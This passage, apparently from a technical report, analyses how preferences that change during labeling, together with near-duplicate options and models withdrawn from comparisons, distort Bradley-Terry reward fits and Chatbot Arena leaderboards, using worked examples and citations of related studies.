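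|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 48.9% | 50.0% | 51.1% | C |
| With two copies of A | 49.5% | 49.3% | 52.3% | C |
| With two copies of B | 50.1% | 50.0% | 49.9% | A |
| With two copies of C | 47.7% | 50.7% | 50.5% | B |

Each copy of B adds a rival that A beats 51% of the time and that beats C 51% of the time. Two copies are enough to reverse the whole ranking, even though the labelers' tastes and the mean utilities of A, B and C have not changed.

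The margins are tiny because the label share is close to the tipping point. With equal label shares, A leads comfortably, and a majority prefers it to each rival. Even then, six copies of C would put B ahead of A, because B beats C slightly more often than A does.

Copies matter when preferences change because a single set of scores can't reproduce the mixed win rates, and adding rivals changes which errors the fit makes. If preferences had never changed, the pooled labels would follow a single Bradley-Terry model, and with unlimited labels the fit would recover that model's utilities whichever options were present.

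Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, studied this problem for responses that are nearly but not exactly the same. They call a method robust if adding a near-copy of a response changes the scores as little as desired, provided the two are similar enough. They proved that the standard fit, with a penalty on large scores, is not robust. They also trained neural reward models on descriptions of Paris, with a language model playing three types of labeler who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. On the original data, descriptions that focused on romance received the highest average score. With near-copies added to the data, descriptions that focused on art scored highest. Procaccia and colleagues caution that this case doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. Their remedy gives each response less weight the more it resembles others,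 so that a group of near-copies shares roughly the weight of one response.

A chatbot often produces several versions of the same answer, so RLHF data is likely to contain near-copies. The review *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that comparing near-copies with each other adds little information, yet the number of them can affect both the scores and how often the trained chatbot gives one of them as its answer.

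### How much mean utility the fit can lose

The examples so far show that the fit can miss the option with the highest mean utility, but not how much mean utility this can lose. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by a ratio called distortion, which is the highest achievable mean utility divided by the mean utility of the chosen option, in the worst case and with unlimited labels. The paper considers users with different utilities, each of whom follows a Bradley-Terry model. We can replace the users with periods if we weight each period by its share of the labels.

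The bounds depend on the range of the utilities. Suppose they lie between 0 and some maximum M, and let

K = (M/2) · (1 + e^(−M)) / (1 − e^(−M)).

K is the ratio of the curve σ's slope at zero to its average slope between 0 and M, so it measures how much the curve flattens. Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of the Borda count is at most K². Their proof replaces the curve with straight lines above and below it to bound win rates by mean utilities. These lines first show that the average option has at most K times the mean utility of the Borda winner. Using them again to bring in the best option multiplies the bound by another factor of K. For large M, the distortion of the Borda count is at least about M in the worst case, and the upper bound grows like M²/4.

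In the first example M is 4, so K is 2.07 and K² is 4.3. The actual loss is much smaller. It is largest when the early share is just above 58.5%. There A has a mean utility of 1.66, but the fit ranks C first with 1.17, which gives a ratio of 1.4. This ratio depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding 1 point to every utility would leave all the labels the same but lower the ratio to 1.2, so a distortion figure means little unless zero on the utility scale has a definite meaning.

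Some of this loss is unavoidable with pooled labels. Suppose an option leads every rival by 4 points in a period with 17% of the labels and trails them by 0.4 points in the remaining 83%. Its pooled win rate against each rival is 50%, so if the rivals are equal, all options look the same in the data. Yet its mean utility is about twice theirs. Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove that when each person gives only one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below K for large numbers of options. A randomized voting rule achieves this limit, but the Borda count does not.

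The guarantee becomes much weaker when training must keep the chatbot close to its earlier behavior. Gölz and colleagues describe a case in which the chatbot can realistically choose only between responses P and Q, because a third response, R, was too rare before training to become common. Most of the labels, however, compare P or Q with R. Most labelers like R best and slightly prefer P to Q, while a tiny minority strongly favors Q. Since P and Q both lose to R almost every time, the minority's labels are enough to give Q the better record. Training then makes the chatbot answer with Q, although P has far higher mean utility, and the distortion can grow exponentially with M. The same happens under even sampling if the data contain many copies of R. This worst case relies on a mismatch between the responses in the labels and those the chatbot normally gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open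 how bad the distortion can get when the labels match the chatbot's own output.

### When users look at the top of a leaderboard

Users may try several models from the top of a leaderboard, so a late favorite can still serve late users well if it comes second or third. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a Bradley-Terry ranking leaves large groups without a model they like near the top. It uses a condition called local stability, which the top k models satisfy if, for every model outside the top k, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to all of the top k.

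Suppose 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. The larger group could equally be users from an early period and the smaller group users from a late one. The fit ranks the models as the larger group does, so the top three are a, b and c. But 40% of users prefer f to all three, which is more than the permitted third. Late users who tried only the top three would see only the three models they like least.

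The pooled win rates can't reveal this problem. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population with the same win rates for every pair, but where each user's favorite is a, b or c. The fit returns the same ranking for both populations, and its top three suit every user in the second. For k = 1, the condition also puts no limit on which option wins, since no model can have the support of more than all users. The single winner is what matters most for a chatbot that gives one answer.

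Haghtalab and colleagues tested whether a real leaderboard might violate local stability by simulating users from votes that Chatbot Arena released in 2025. They took the top 20 models and fitted a separate ranking for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then gave each simulated user a ranking that varied around one of these. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the top four and the top five models in the overall Bradley-Terry ranking both violated local stability. With more variation, only the top five did. With the most variation, neither did, because no large group of users shared the same preferences.

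## How pooled comparisons can form a cycle

When 60% of the labels are early, the example in section 3 produces a cycle: most labels favor A over B, most favor B over C, and most favor C over A. The labelers in each period had a consistent order of preference, so the cycle comes from pooling. Whether pooling can produce a cycle depends on the number of periods, their shares of the labels, and the noise in the labels.

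### Three periods whose orders rotate

The simplest case has three periods with equal label shares and labelers who always choose the option they rank higher.

| Period | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B in periods 1 and 3, B beats C in periods 1 and 2, and C beats A in periods 2 and 3, so each of these pooled win rates is two thirds. Each option wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so its Borda count is 50%. Because the Borda counts are equal, the fit gives every option the same score and predicts an even split for each pair, as it would if labelers had been indifferent.

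*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) works through the same three orders with raters in place of periods. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the idea of such cycles to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet formalized it in 1785, and it is usually called Condorcet's paradox.

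The cycle doesn't require equal shares. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that with three types of annotator, the cycle persists as long as each type has less than half of the labels, and the same condition applies to periods. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, A beats B in 65% of the labels, B beats C in 75% and C beats A in 60%. The Borda counts are then 52.5% for A, 55% for B and 42.5% for C. B ranks first although more labelers like A best, because B is the last choice in only 25% of the labels and A in 35%.

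The tie in the equal-share case also depends on even sampling. Suppose nobody compared C with A. The fit would reproduce the two remaining win rates exactly, rank A over B over C, and predict that A beats C 80% of the time, even though C would win two thirds of those comparisons. If the comparisons between A and B were missing instead, B would rank first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* also concludes that the result of a single reward fit depends on which comparisons the data contain.

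If every labeler is consistent, each labeler's order of preference agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The three win rates therefore add up to at most 200%, so the lowest of them can reach two thirds but no more. In longer cycles, the lowest win rate can be higher. For example, if the ranking of ten options rotates by one place in each of ten equal periods, each option beats the next in 90% of the labels.

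Colin Blyth described such cases in *Some Probability Paradoxes in Choice from Among Random Alternatives* (1972). He showed that three random quantities X, Y and Z can form a cycle in which X probably exceeds Y, Y probably exceeds Z and Z probably exceeds X. Utilities with hidden context are random quantities of this kind, since picking a label at random also picks its period. The period affects all the options at once, so the utilities are not independent. For independent quantities, *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) gives a limit of three quarters on the strength of a cycle, however many options it contains. The cycle among the ten rotating options is well above this limit.

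Noise weakens the cycle. If labelers in the three rotating periods follow a Bradley-Terry model with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, A leads B by 1 point in two periods and trails by 2 points in the other. A's pooled win rate against B is then 52.7%, down from 66.7% without noise. It stays above 50% only because the flattening described in section 3 makes two leads of 1 point count for more than one deficit of 2 points.

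### Two periods

Two periods can't produce a cycle if labelers always choose the option they rank higher. If one period has more labels, the pooled majorities follow its order. If the shares are equal, a pair has a majority only when both periods rank it the same way, so every majority fits a single consistent order and the majorities can't form a cycle.

With Bradley-Terry noise and equal label shares there is no cycle either. Let d₁ and d₂ be the utility of a minus the utility of b in the two periods. Since 1 − σ(d₂) = σ(−d₂),

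p(a, b) > 1/2 exactly when σ(d₁) > σ(−d₂), which means d₁ + d₂ > 0.

But d₁ + d₂ is the difference between the options' total utilities over the two periods. The pooled majorities therefore follow the order of the totals, so they can't form a cycle.

So for two equal periods, the majorities always agree with mean utility, however much tastes changed between them. The fit may still differ from both. In section 3, the long answer had the highest mean utility and won a majority against each short answer, but the fit ranked it second.

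The proof fails when the shares are unequal, because the two gaps no longer count equally. The running example from section 3 shows how. The figures in the rest of this part were calculated for this report.

| Pair | Late win rate above 50% | Early win rate below 50% | Early share at which the majority flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 38.1 points | 23.1 points | 62.2% |
| B over C | 38.1 points | 23.1 points | 62.2% |
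| A over C | 48.2 points | 38.1 points | 55.9% |

A's utility lead among late labelers and its utility deficit among early labelers are both twice as large against C as against B. Because of the flattening, the late lead grows by only 10 points, while the smaller early deficit grows by 15. Early labelers can therefore overturn A's majority over C with a smaller share of the pool than they need to overturn A's majority over B or B's over C. When their share is between about 55.9% and 62.2%, the pooled comparisons form a cycle in which C beats A, A still beats B, and B still beats C.

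This range depends on how noisy the labels are. If all the utilities were twice as large, it would run from 50.9% to 55.9%, and if they were half as large, from 62.2% to 65.4%. Both ranges are narrower, and the range shrinks to nothing as the labels become either perfectly consistent or completely random.

At a 60% early share, A beats B in 51.4% of the labels, B beats C in 51.4%, and C beats A in 53.6%. The fitted scores (+0.03 for C, 0 for B and −0.03 for A) reverse the first two majorities, which are the two that agree with mean utility.

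Every ranking must contradict at least one majority in a cycle, and the win totals determine which ones the fit contradicts. Let x, y and z be the margins above 50% of the majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A. A's win total is then 1 + x − z and B's is 1 + y − x, so A ranks above B only if 2x is larger than y + z. The fit therefore keeps a majority in a three-option cycle only if its margin is above the average of the three. Here the margins are 1.4, 1.4 and 3.6 points, with an average of 2.1, so the fit keeps only C's majority over A. In section 2, the fit removed a circular component from the win rates of three options. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that it does the same for any number of options when all win rates are close to 50%.

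A developer would have trouble noticing this cycle. It takes about 5,300 labels for a pair to put a 51.4% majority two standard errors above an even split, and even then the observed lead would be smaller than two standard errors about half the time. With 101 labels per pair, the recorded majorities would form the true cycle only about 28% of the time, while three identical options would form a cycle by chance 25% of the time.

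### What a cycle says about people and periods

Consistent labelers can produce a cycle when their choices are pooled, so the cycle isn't evidence that any of them was confused. But some people do make circular choices. In 1954, Kenneth May reported an experiment in which 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. X was very intelligent, plain and well off. Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Thirty-nine students preferred X to Y, 57 preferred Y to Z, and 33 preferred Z to X.

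The group's choices formed a cycle, and so did the individual choices of 17 students, all in the same direction. Each partner in the cycle is better than the next on two of the three traits, so the choices of anyone who just counts traits will form a cycle. Manuela Cattelan's review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) attributes such cycles in general to different aspects of the options prevailing in different comparisons.

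May's 62 students cast 129 votes in the direction of the cycle. Consistent students can cast at most two each, or 124 in all, so the totals alone show that at least five students chose in a circle. Seventeen actually did, and without them the group's cycle disappears: Y beats X by 23 to 22, X beats Z by 29 to 16, and Y beats Z by 40 to 5. In the running example, by contrast, the three win rates add up to only 156%, well below the limit of 200%, so the pooled labels give no evidence that anyone chose in a circle.

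This test fails if comparisons of different pairs come from different periods. Suppose early labelers rank A over B over C and late labelers hold the reverse order. If the developer collects the comparisons of A with B and of B with C early, and those of A with C late, the data form a cycle in which every win rate is 100%. Two periods are enough to produce this cycle, even when every labeler is consistent and there is no noise. A developer therefore has to check when each pair was compared before drawing conclusions from a cycle.

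Under even sampling, a cycle too strong to be due to chance rules out a single set of utilities with Bradley-Terry noise, but it doesn't show that time caused the cycle. The three rotating orders could belong to three groups of labelers who all worked in the same week. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) finds cycles with no people involved, by treating measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters that rank language models. It reports at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, an exam-style test. The search method favors a high count, because it tried every group of three out of six measures and counted a subject if any group produced a cycle.

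We can infer even less from the absence of a cycle, since two equal periods can't produce one however much their tastes differ. A poor fit doesn't imply a cycle either. The 60/40 example in section 2 had a circular component of 18 points, but its majorities still formed a consistent order, with A over B, A over C and B over C. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) makes the general point that the majorities form a cycle only if the circular part of the comparisons outweighs the part that scores can represent.

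### How often cycles appear in comparisons of language models

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) gives an early count of cycles, using about 245,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 57 models. Its appendix reports 393 cycles, or 1.3% of the 29,260 possible groups of three models. A smaller, more controlled dataset of 11 models had 19 cycles, or 11.5% of its groups, with only about 52 votes per pair. The paper also examines chains in which one model beat a second and the second beat a third. A Bradley-Terry ranking kept 77.29% of these chains in order, more than the three other methods tested. This percentage is sometimes a poor guide to cycles, because a ranking can also misplace models whose majorities are consistent.

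Daynauth and colleagues compared these counts with what random choices would give and concluded that the inconsistencies were insignificant. The test doesn't quite support that conclusion, because random choices would make a quarter of all groups circular. Finding far fewer shows only that the voters weren't choosing at random, and some of the 393 cycles could still be real.

Chance accounts for many cycles in small datasets. *Game Arena* (2026), which ranks language models by their results in strategy games, found no cycles in its full data but about two per random sample of 1,000 games from that data.

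Cycles also tend to vanish when many prompts are averaged. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4-Turbo compared the answers of 20 language models. On single prompts, its judgments of three models were inconsistent 4.0% to 8.5% of the time, most often when the models were similar in quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the rate was 21% to 23%, not far below that of coin flips. Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all prompts left no cycle among the 20 models.

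The most careful measurement for human votes, by Xing, found slightly more circularity than chance explains. It used 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models and included only pairs with at least 100 such votes. Xing found that 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was circular, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Votes simulated from the best Bradley-Terry fit had a circular share of 2.5% on average, and fewer than one simulation in a hundred reached the observed value. The excess became weaker, and was no longer significant at the 5% level, when ties counted as half a win for each side. No single group of three models stood out as a cycle.

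Even real cycles may not change the top of a leaderboard. In another set of Chatbot Arena votes, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other selected model, although the votes did not put all the models in a consistent order. Modeling cycles also seems to have little practical benefit, since Bakshi and colleagues found that methods built to represent them predicted new Arena votes hardly any better.

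Chawla and colleagues come closest to tracing inconsistent comparisons to a mixture of consistent orders. They repeatedly asked seven language models to compare jokes, city populations, atomic half-lives and the people in moral dilemmas. In nearly every case they could reject a single order with independent noise, even with the prompt wording and the order of presentation held fixed. A mixture of up to five orders often predicted unseen pairs better than a single order did. Human answers to the moral dilemmas, which asked whom a runaway car should sacrifice, split into three orders with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest favored sparing children and pregnant women, and the second favored sparing doctors and executives.

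Their test is stricter than a search for cycles because it also counts cases where A beats C, but by a smaller margin than A beats B or B beats C. They acknowledge that correlated noise could produce similar patterns. The orders in their mixtures are undated, so the human ones could belong to different people, moods or months.

None of these studies traces a cycle to time. Xing notes that pooling votes over prompts and people could explain the circular share, but does not separate the votes by date. Bakshi and colleagues fit separate scores for each week, but they did so to check whether votes between related models were still unusually lopsided, not to look for cycles. Chen and colleagues followed dated votes on unchanged models, but gave each model one rating for the whole period, so their analysis could not reveal a cycle. Daynauth and colleagues had about 150 votes per pair on average.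 A cycle as faint as the one in the running example would need about 35 times as many before its weakest majorities were two standard errors from an even split.

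## What happens when options enter or leave during labeling

The theorem behind the Borda ranking assumes that labelers compare every pair of options equally often in every period. Few real datasets come close to meeting this condition. Arena (formerly LMArena), the company that runs Chatbot Arena, added 13 models to its text leaderboard in September 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), and it regularly retires old ones. Voters can't compare a new model with one retired two years earlier. In RLHF, a kind of response drops out of the comparisons when the latest chatbot stops producing it, and its record then reflects only the preferences of labelers in the early batches.

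### The best fit with unequal counts

Let N(a, b) be the number of labels that compare a with b, over all periods. Each pair now counts in the loss in proportion to its labels, and the condition for the best fit becomes

Σ_b N(a, b) · σ(s(a) − s(b)) = Σ_b N(a, b) · p(a, b), where b runs over the other options.

The right side is the number of comparisons that a won, so each option's predicted wins still equal its actual wins. But the second half of the proof in section 2 fails because the weights on the left differ between options.

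If preferences never change, uneven comparison counts do no harm. With unlimited labels, the fit still recovers the true utilities, as long as the comparisons link all the options. Uneven counts become a problem when no single set of scores can reproduce the win rates, because the counts then determine which errors the fit makes.

A Borda ranking does survive if both options in every comparison are independent draws from one fixed distribution D. In that case N(a, b) is proportional to D(a) · D(b), and dividing a's equation by D(a) leaves

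Σ_b D(b) · σ(s(a) − s(b)) = Σ_b D(b) · p(a, b).

Including the term b = a adds D(a)/2 to both sides. The left side is then the same increasing function of s(a) for every option, so the options rank by a Borda count that weights each rival by how often it is drawn. Shirali and colleagues derived this weighted count for DPO.

The weights can decide the winner. In the example of responses X, Y and Z from section 2, half of the labelers like X best, the other half like Y best, and Z comes second for both. Shirali and colleagues draw X and Y equally often and vary the rate for Z. Y ranks above X when Z makes up 2% of the draws, but the order switches at about 3.7%, so X is ahead at 4%. Y beats X in 50.2% of their comparisons, which keeps it ahead while Z is rare. But X beats Z 57.5% of the time and Y beats Z only 52.0%, so drawing Z slightly more often puts X ahead.

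The weighted Borda counts of X and Y differ by about a tenth of a percentage point or less at both rates, so no realistic dataset would reveal the switch. The example shows that, in principle, more labels don't remove the dependence on sampling. The same dependence appeared in Shirali and colleagues' survey question about electric vehicles, where the answers were further apart. When they shifted a fifth of the sampling from some answers to others, a different answer came first.

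If the distribution changes between periods, N(a, b) is proportional to Σ_t w_t · D_t(a) · D_t(b). This sum usually isn't a product of one factor for a and another for b, so no single weighting of the rivals fits every option's equation, and the guarantee no longer holds. An option that enters late or leaves early is the extreme case, since its D_t is zero in some periods.

### Two options that never meet

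Suppose option A leaves just before option C enters, and B is present throughout. This example and the others below without a named source are calculations made for this report.

| Option | Early utility | Late utility | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | B, early only |
| B | 1 | −2 | A early, C late |
| C | 0 | 0 | B, late only |

A beats B in 73% of the early labels, and C beats B in 88% of the late ones. The model has two free score differences to fit these two win rates, so it matches both exactly by scoring A 1 point above B and C 2 points above B. This puts C 1 point above A, so the model predicts that C would beat A 73% of the time. But in both periods, A would have beaten C 88% of the time.

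Labelers never changed their minds about A or C. The error comes entirely from B, because the fitted gap between A and C is the sum of two gaps from different periods:

s(A) − s(C) = [u₁(A) − u₁(B)] + [u₂(B) − u₂(C)].

If B's utility had stayed the same, it would have cancelled and left the true gap of 2 points. But B lost 3 points between the periods, so the computed gap is 2 − 3 = −1. In a longer chain, where each option overlaps only with its neighbors, the changes in the linking options' utilities add up. If five linking options each lose 0.3 points between being compared with their predecessor and being compared with their successor, the newest option scores 1.5 points too high relative to the oldest. Changes in opposite directions would partly cancel, but a steady trend away from older styles of answer would make the error grow with each link.

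Under even sampling, an option that labelers prefer in every period can't rank below the other. Suppose u_t(A) is larger than u_t(C) in every period t. Since σ is a rising function, A beats any third option b more often than C does:

σ(u_t(A) − u_t(b)) > σ(u_t(C) − u_t(b)).

A also wins more than half of its direct comparisons with C, so A's win total is higher than C's in each period. Even sampling gives both options the same period weights w_t, so A's pooled total is also higher, and the theorem implies that its score is too. If sampling is even and label shares are equal, the utilities in the table would give win totals of 1.74 for A, 0.69 for C and 0.57 for B.

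Sampling doesn't have to be fully even to correct the order. If A and C had overlapped for a while, A would rank first once the pair A–C had about 20% as many labels as each of the other pairs. A second linking option can also help. If an option E has utility 0 in both periods, and labelers compare all the options present equally often (A, B and E early, then B, C and E late), the fit puts A about 0.63 points above C. The order is then right, but the predicted win rate for A is 65%, still well short of 88%.

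E works because A and C are now compared with the same other options equally often. Whenever this is true of two options, the one with more recorded wins gets the higher score, regardless of the other counts. A developer can arrange this by keeping a few fixed responses or models in the comparisons throughout labeling. The method depends on choosing options whose standing is unlikely to change, since a fixed set of only options like B would leave the original error in place.

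### Withdrawn models on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied how withdrawing models affects the Chatbot Arena ranking. Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models there. They found that the operators had withdrawn 205 of 243 public models without notice, by cutting how often voters saw them to almost zero. The official list of retired models included only 47. Overall, 80% of proprietary models and just under 90% of open ones were withdrawn or inactive.

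Meanwhile, the mix of prompts changed. Singh and colleagues report that prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025. Mathematics, coding and longer conversations also became more common. A model that was good at Russian but left in 2023 had little chance to benefit from that skill.

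A simulation tested the effects of this combination using four models, A to D, and two types of task. Each pair of models had a separate win rate for each type. For example, B beat D 90% of the time on the first type but 20% on the second. The simulation had two phases of 1,000 battles each. Phase one used mostly the first type of task, and phase two shifted toward the second. In one version all four models took part throughout, and in the other D left after phase one.

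Every model's Bradley-Terry rank differed between the two versions. When D was withdrawn, A and D ranked lower, and B and C ranked higher. B's record against D shows one reason. If each phase had contained only one type of task and an equal number of battles between B and D, B's win rate over D would have been 55% with D present throughout. With D gone after phase one, it would have stayed at 90%, because the later battles that would have lowered it didn't take place.

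Singh and colleagues treat the ranking from the full version as the true one. It is a fair baseline for measuring the effect of D's withdrawal, but it averages over two phases with different mixes of tasks and describes neither phase. Finding the best model for the current tasks would require different weights even if no model had left. The win rates were also chosen to make the models' strengths differ sharply between tasks, so the simulation shows that a withdrawal can reorder a whole leaderboard, but not how often this happens.

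In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed several of the paper's other claims, especially about the benefits of private testing before release, and explained that the site showed the best models more often to improve the user experience. LMArena promised to mark retired models explicitly but did not discuss the simulation of withdrawals. It seems to have kept this promise, since its current policy says that a public list records every model retired from battles.

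A later study measured how much real rankings depend on individual models. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, took a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes on 64 models, deleted the most influential model and all its votes (6.2% of the total), and refitted the rest. Twenty-eight other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. The best predictor of a model's influence was how well connected it was to the others.

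These figures describe a worst case. Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the removed model's votes, whereas a retired model's old votes normally stay in the data. Many of the models were also nearly tied. On the same dataset, deleting five well-chosen votes changed which model came first, so part of the reshuffling probably reflects scores that were too close to separate. On MT-Bench, a smaller set of comparisons, deleting the most influential model changed no ranks.

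### Why the comparisons must connect

Withdrawals can also leave too few comparisons to determine the scores. The condition in section 1 comes from a 1957 result by L. R. Ford, which Singh and colleagues cite. It requires that however we split the options into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. The condition fails if one group won every comparison with the other, or if the groups were never compared. In the second case, we can add any number to all the scores in one group without changing the predictions for any comparison in the data, so the ranking is meaningful only within each group.

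A small penalty on large scores makes the software return an answer in both cases, which can hide the problem. Suppose a group of options was never compared with the rest, and the penalized equation from section 2 is summed over that group. Each comparison inside the group adds exactly one win to both the predicted and observed totals, so the totals cancel and only λ · Σ s(a) = 0 remains. The average score of each separate group is therefore zero. If one group held the models of 2023 and the other those of 2026, the best old model would rank above the average new one, even though no voter had compared models across the two groups.

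Singh and colleagues tested sparse comparisons by simulating 2,000 battles among seven models of known strength. The fit recovered the true order when any two models could be paired, but misplaced four of the seven when only some pairings were allowed. Preferences were constant in this simulation, so the errors came from a lack of information. More battles would eventually correct them, as long as the allowed pairings still connect all the models.

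More votes would not correct the ranking in the example of A, B and C above. A and B each beat the other some of the time, and so do B and C, so the comparisons are connected and satisfy Ford's condition. A unique best fit therefore exists, and it reproduces every recorded win rate, but it puts A and C in the wrong order. Connectivity guarantees that the data determine the scores. Whether those scores carry over from one period to another depends on whether the options linking the periods kept their standing.

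LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) explains that votes involving retired models stay in the fit because they carry information about the remaining models and so reduce the variance of the scores. These votes also link models that were never compared directly. But keeping them is risky, because each one records how a model did with the prompts and voters of its time.

### What equal weights can repair

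In July 2025, LMArena changed its fit to weight battles in inverse proportion to how frequently they appear. The changelog gives the reason that new models have few votes and retired ones can't collect any more. It gives no formula, but the natural reading is that each vote on a pair gets a weight proportional to 1/N(a, b), so that every pair has the same total weight. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the same feature in the company's open-source ranking code, which produces all its leaderboards.

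Equal weights help where the operator's choices made the counts uneven. Singh and colleagues had found that on a single day a Google or OpenAI model could appear in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the company Reka. As of April 2026, the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allowed more frequent sampling of new and leading models. If every pair has some votes and the win rates don't change over time, equal weights make the fit rank models by the ordinary Borda count, whatever the sampling rates were. In Shirali and colleagues' example, X would rank above Y whether labelers saw Z in 2% of the draws or 4%. That ranking would be consistent but inaccurate, because Y has the higher mean utility.

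The weights would also help rank A and C if the two had overlapped briefly. With 1,000 labels for A–B, 1,000 for B–C and 100 for A–C, an unweighted fit still puts C above A by about 0.36 points. When each pair has equal weight, A comes first, with a win total of 1.61 to C's 1.00.

Giving each rival equal weight makes an option's average noisier when the label counts are uneven. Suppose an option has 900 labels against one rival and 100 against another, and each label is equally noisy. An average that gives each rival half the weight is only as precise as a plain average of 360 labels, even though it uses all 1,000. LMArena accordingly reported wider confidence intervals and more ties after the change.

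Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, describes sampling as typically uniform with some adjustments, and states that because of the weights, the scores "remain unbiased" whatever the sampling probabilities are. That claim is too strong if preferences or prompts change. Weights can't make up for missing votes, and the original example has no labels comparing A and C to weight more heavily. Reweighting the other two pairs wouldn't change the result, because the fit already reproduces both of their win rates.

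Equal weights can fail even when every pair has plenty of labels. Let A have a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0 throughout, while B falls from 3 early to −2 late. A leaves shortly after C arrives, so nearly all labels on A and B are early and nearly all on B and C are late. Treating them as entirely early and entirely late gives these win rates:

| Pair | Period of the labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
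| A over B | Early | 12% |
| C over B | Late | 88% |
| A over C | During the overlap | 73% |

With equal weights, the win totals are 1.15 for C, 1.00 for B and 0.85 for A. C ranks first and A last, even though A was better than C in both periods and won most of their direct comparisons. This happens because A was compared with B when B was at its best, while C was compared with B when B was at its worst. The per-pair weights don't correct for this difference.

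Arena's data have changed in ways that these weights don't address. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles, going back to March. According to Arena, these votes come with longer, harder prompts and more coding. It added corrections for two biases in these votes, toward the answer on the left and toward models from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat, but it described no correction for the different prompts. Models retired before March have no such votes. In July, Arena limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from July 1 onward, without giving a reason, so the model's record there covers a later period than most of its rivals' records.

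Weights would remove the effect of dates only if they equalized the mix of periods within each pair as well as the totals. That would require a date on every label and some labels from every period for every pair. Once A has left, no late labels compare A with B, so there are none to weight. A developer who can still run A could put it back into the comparisons for a few weeks. Otherwise, any late score for A depends on an assumption about how much B's standing has changed.

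## Finding out whether time matters, with and without timestamps

A developer who suspects that preferences changed during labeling may have the date of every label or only the pooled win rates. Pooled win rates can't show whether preferences changed, even with unlimited labels, because very different histories can produce the same rates.

### Different histories, identical labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.4) that no method can always recover the order of the mean utilities from comparisons with hidden context. The proof uses two options, A and B, and a coin flip, whose two outcomes we can read as two periods with equal label shares. Option A always has a utility of 0, and option B has one of two histories.

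| | B's early utility | B's late utility | B's mean utility | B's pooled win rate over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First history | 3 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| Second history | 1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

Labelers always choose the option with the higher utility, so in both histories B wins every early comparison and loses every late one. A method that uses only these labels must return the same scores for both histories. Those scores are wrong for the second history if they rank B above A, and wrong for the first otherwise.

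Dates wouldn't help in this example, because the early labels are the same in both histories and so are the late ones. The labels don't show how strongly people preferred one option. With Bradley-Terry noise they would, since a larger lead produces a more lopsided win rate. B would then win 95% of the early labels and 27% of the late ones in the first history, but 73% and 5% in the second. Even the pooled win rates would differ, at 61% and 39%.

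But noise doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose A has the record against B that Section 3 described, leading by 4 points in 17% of the labels and trailing by 0.4 points in the rest. The pooled win rate is 50%, and A's mean utility is about 0.35 points higher. If we exchange the utilities of A and B, the pooled win rate is still 50%, but B's mean utility is higher. Dates help here, because a developer who knew the periods would see A win 98% and then 40% of the labels before the exchange, and 2% and then 60% after it, and could work out the mean utilities from these figures.

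Procaccia and colleagues proved that, with Bradley-Terry noise, any algorithm's estimate of mean utility can be off by an arbitrarily large amount, even with unlimited labels, two annotators and only two options. For example, suppose A beats B in 70% of the labels from two equal periods. A constant lead of 0.85 points for A would produce this win rate, but so would a lead of 20 points in one period and a deficit of 0.41 in the other, which average to a lead of 9.8.

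Procaccia and colleagues note that the problem can become solvable with enough options. Counting the unknowns suggests why. Two Bradley-Terry periods with n options have 2(n − 1) utility differences and one unknown label share, while the data contain n(n − 1)/2 win rates. With three options, there are three win rates for five unknowns, but with five options there are ten for nine. Having more win rates than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique answer, and the count relies on knowing that there were exactly two periods and that the noise was exactly Bradley-Terry.

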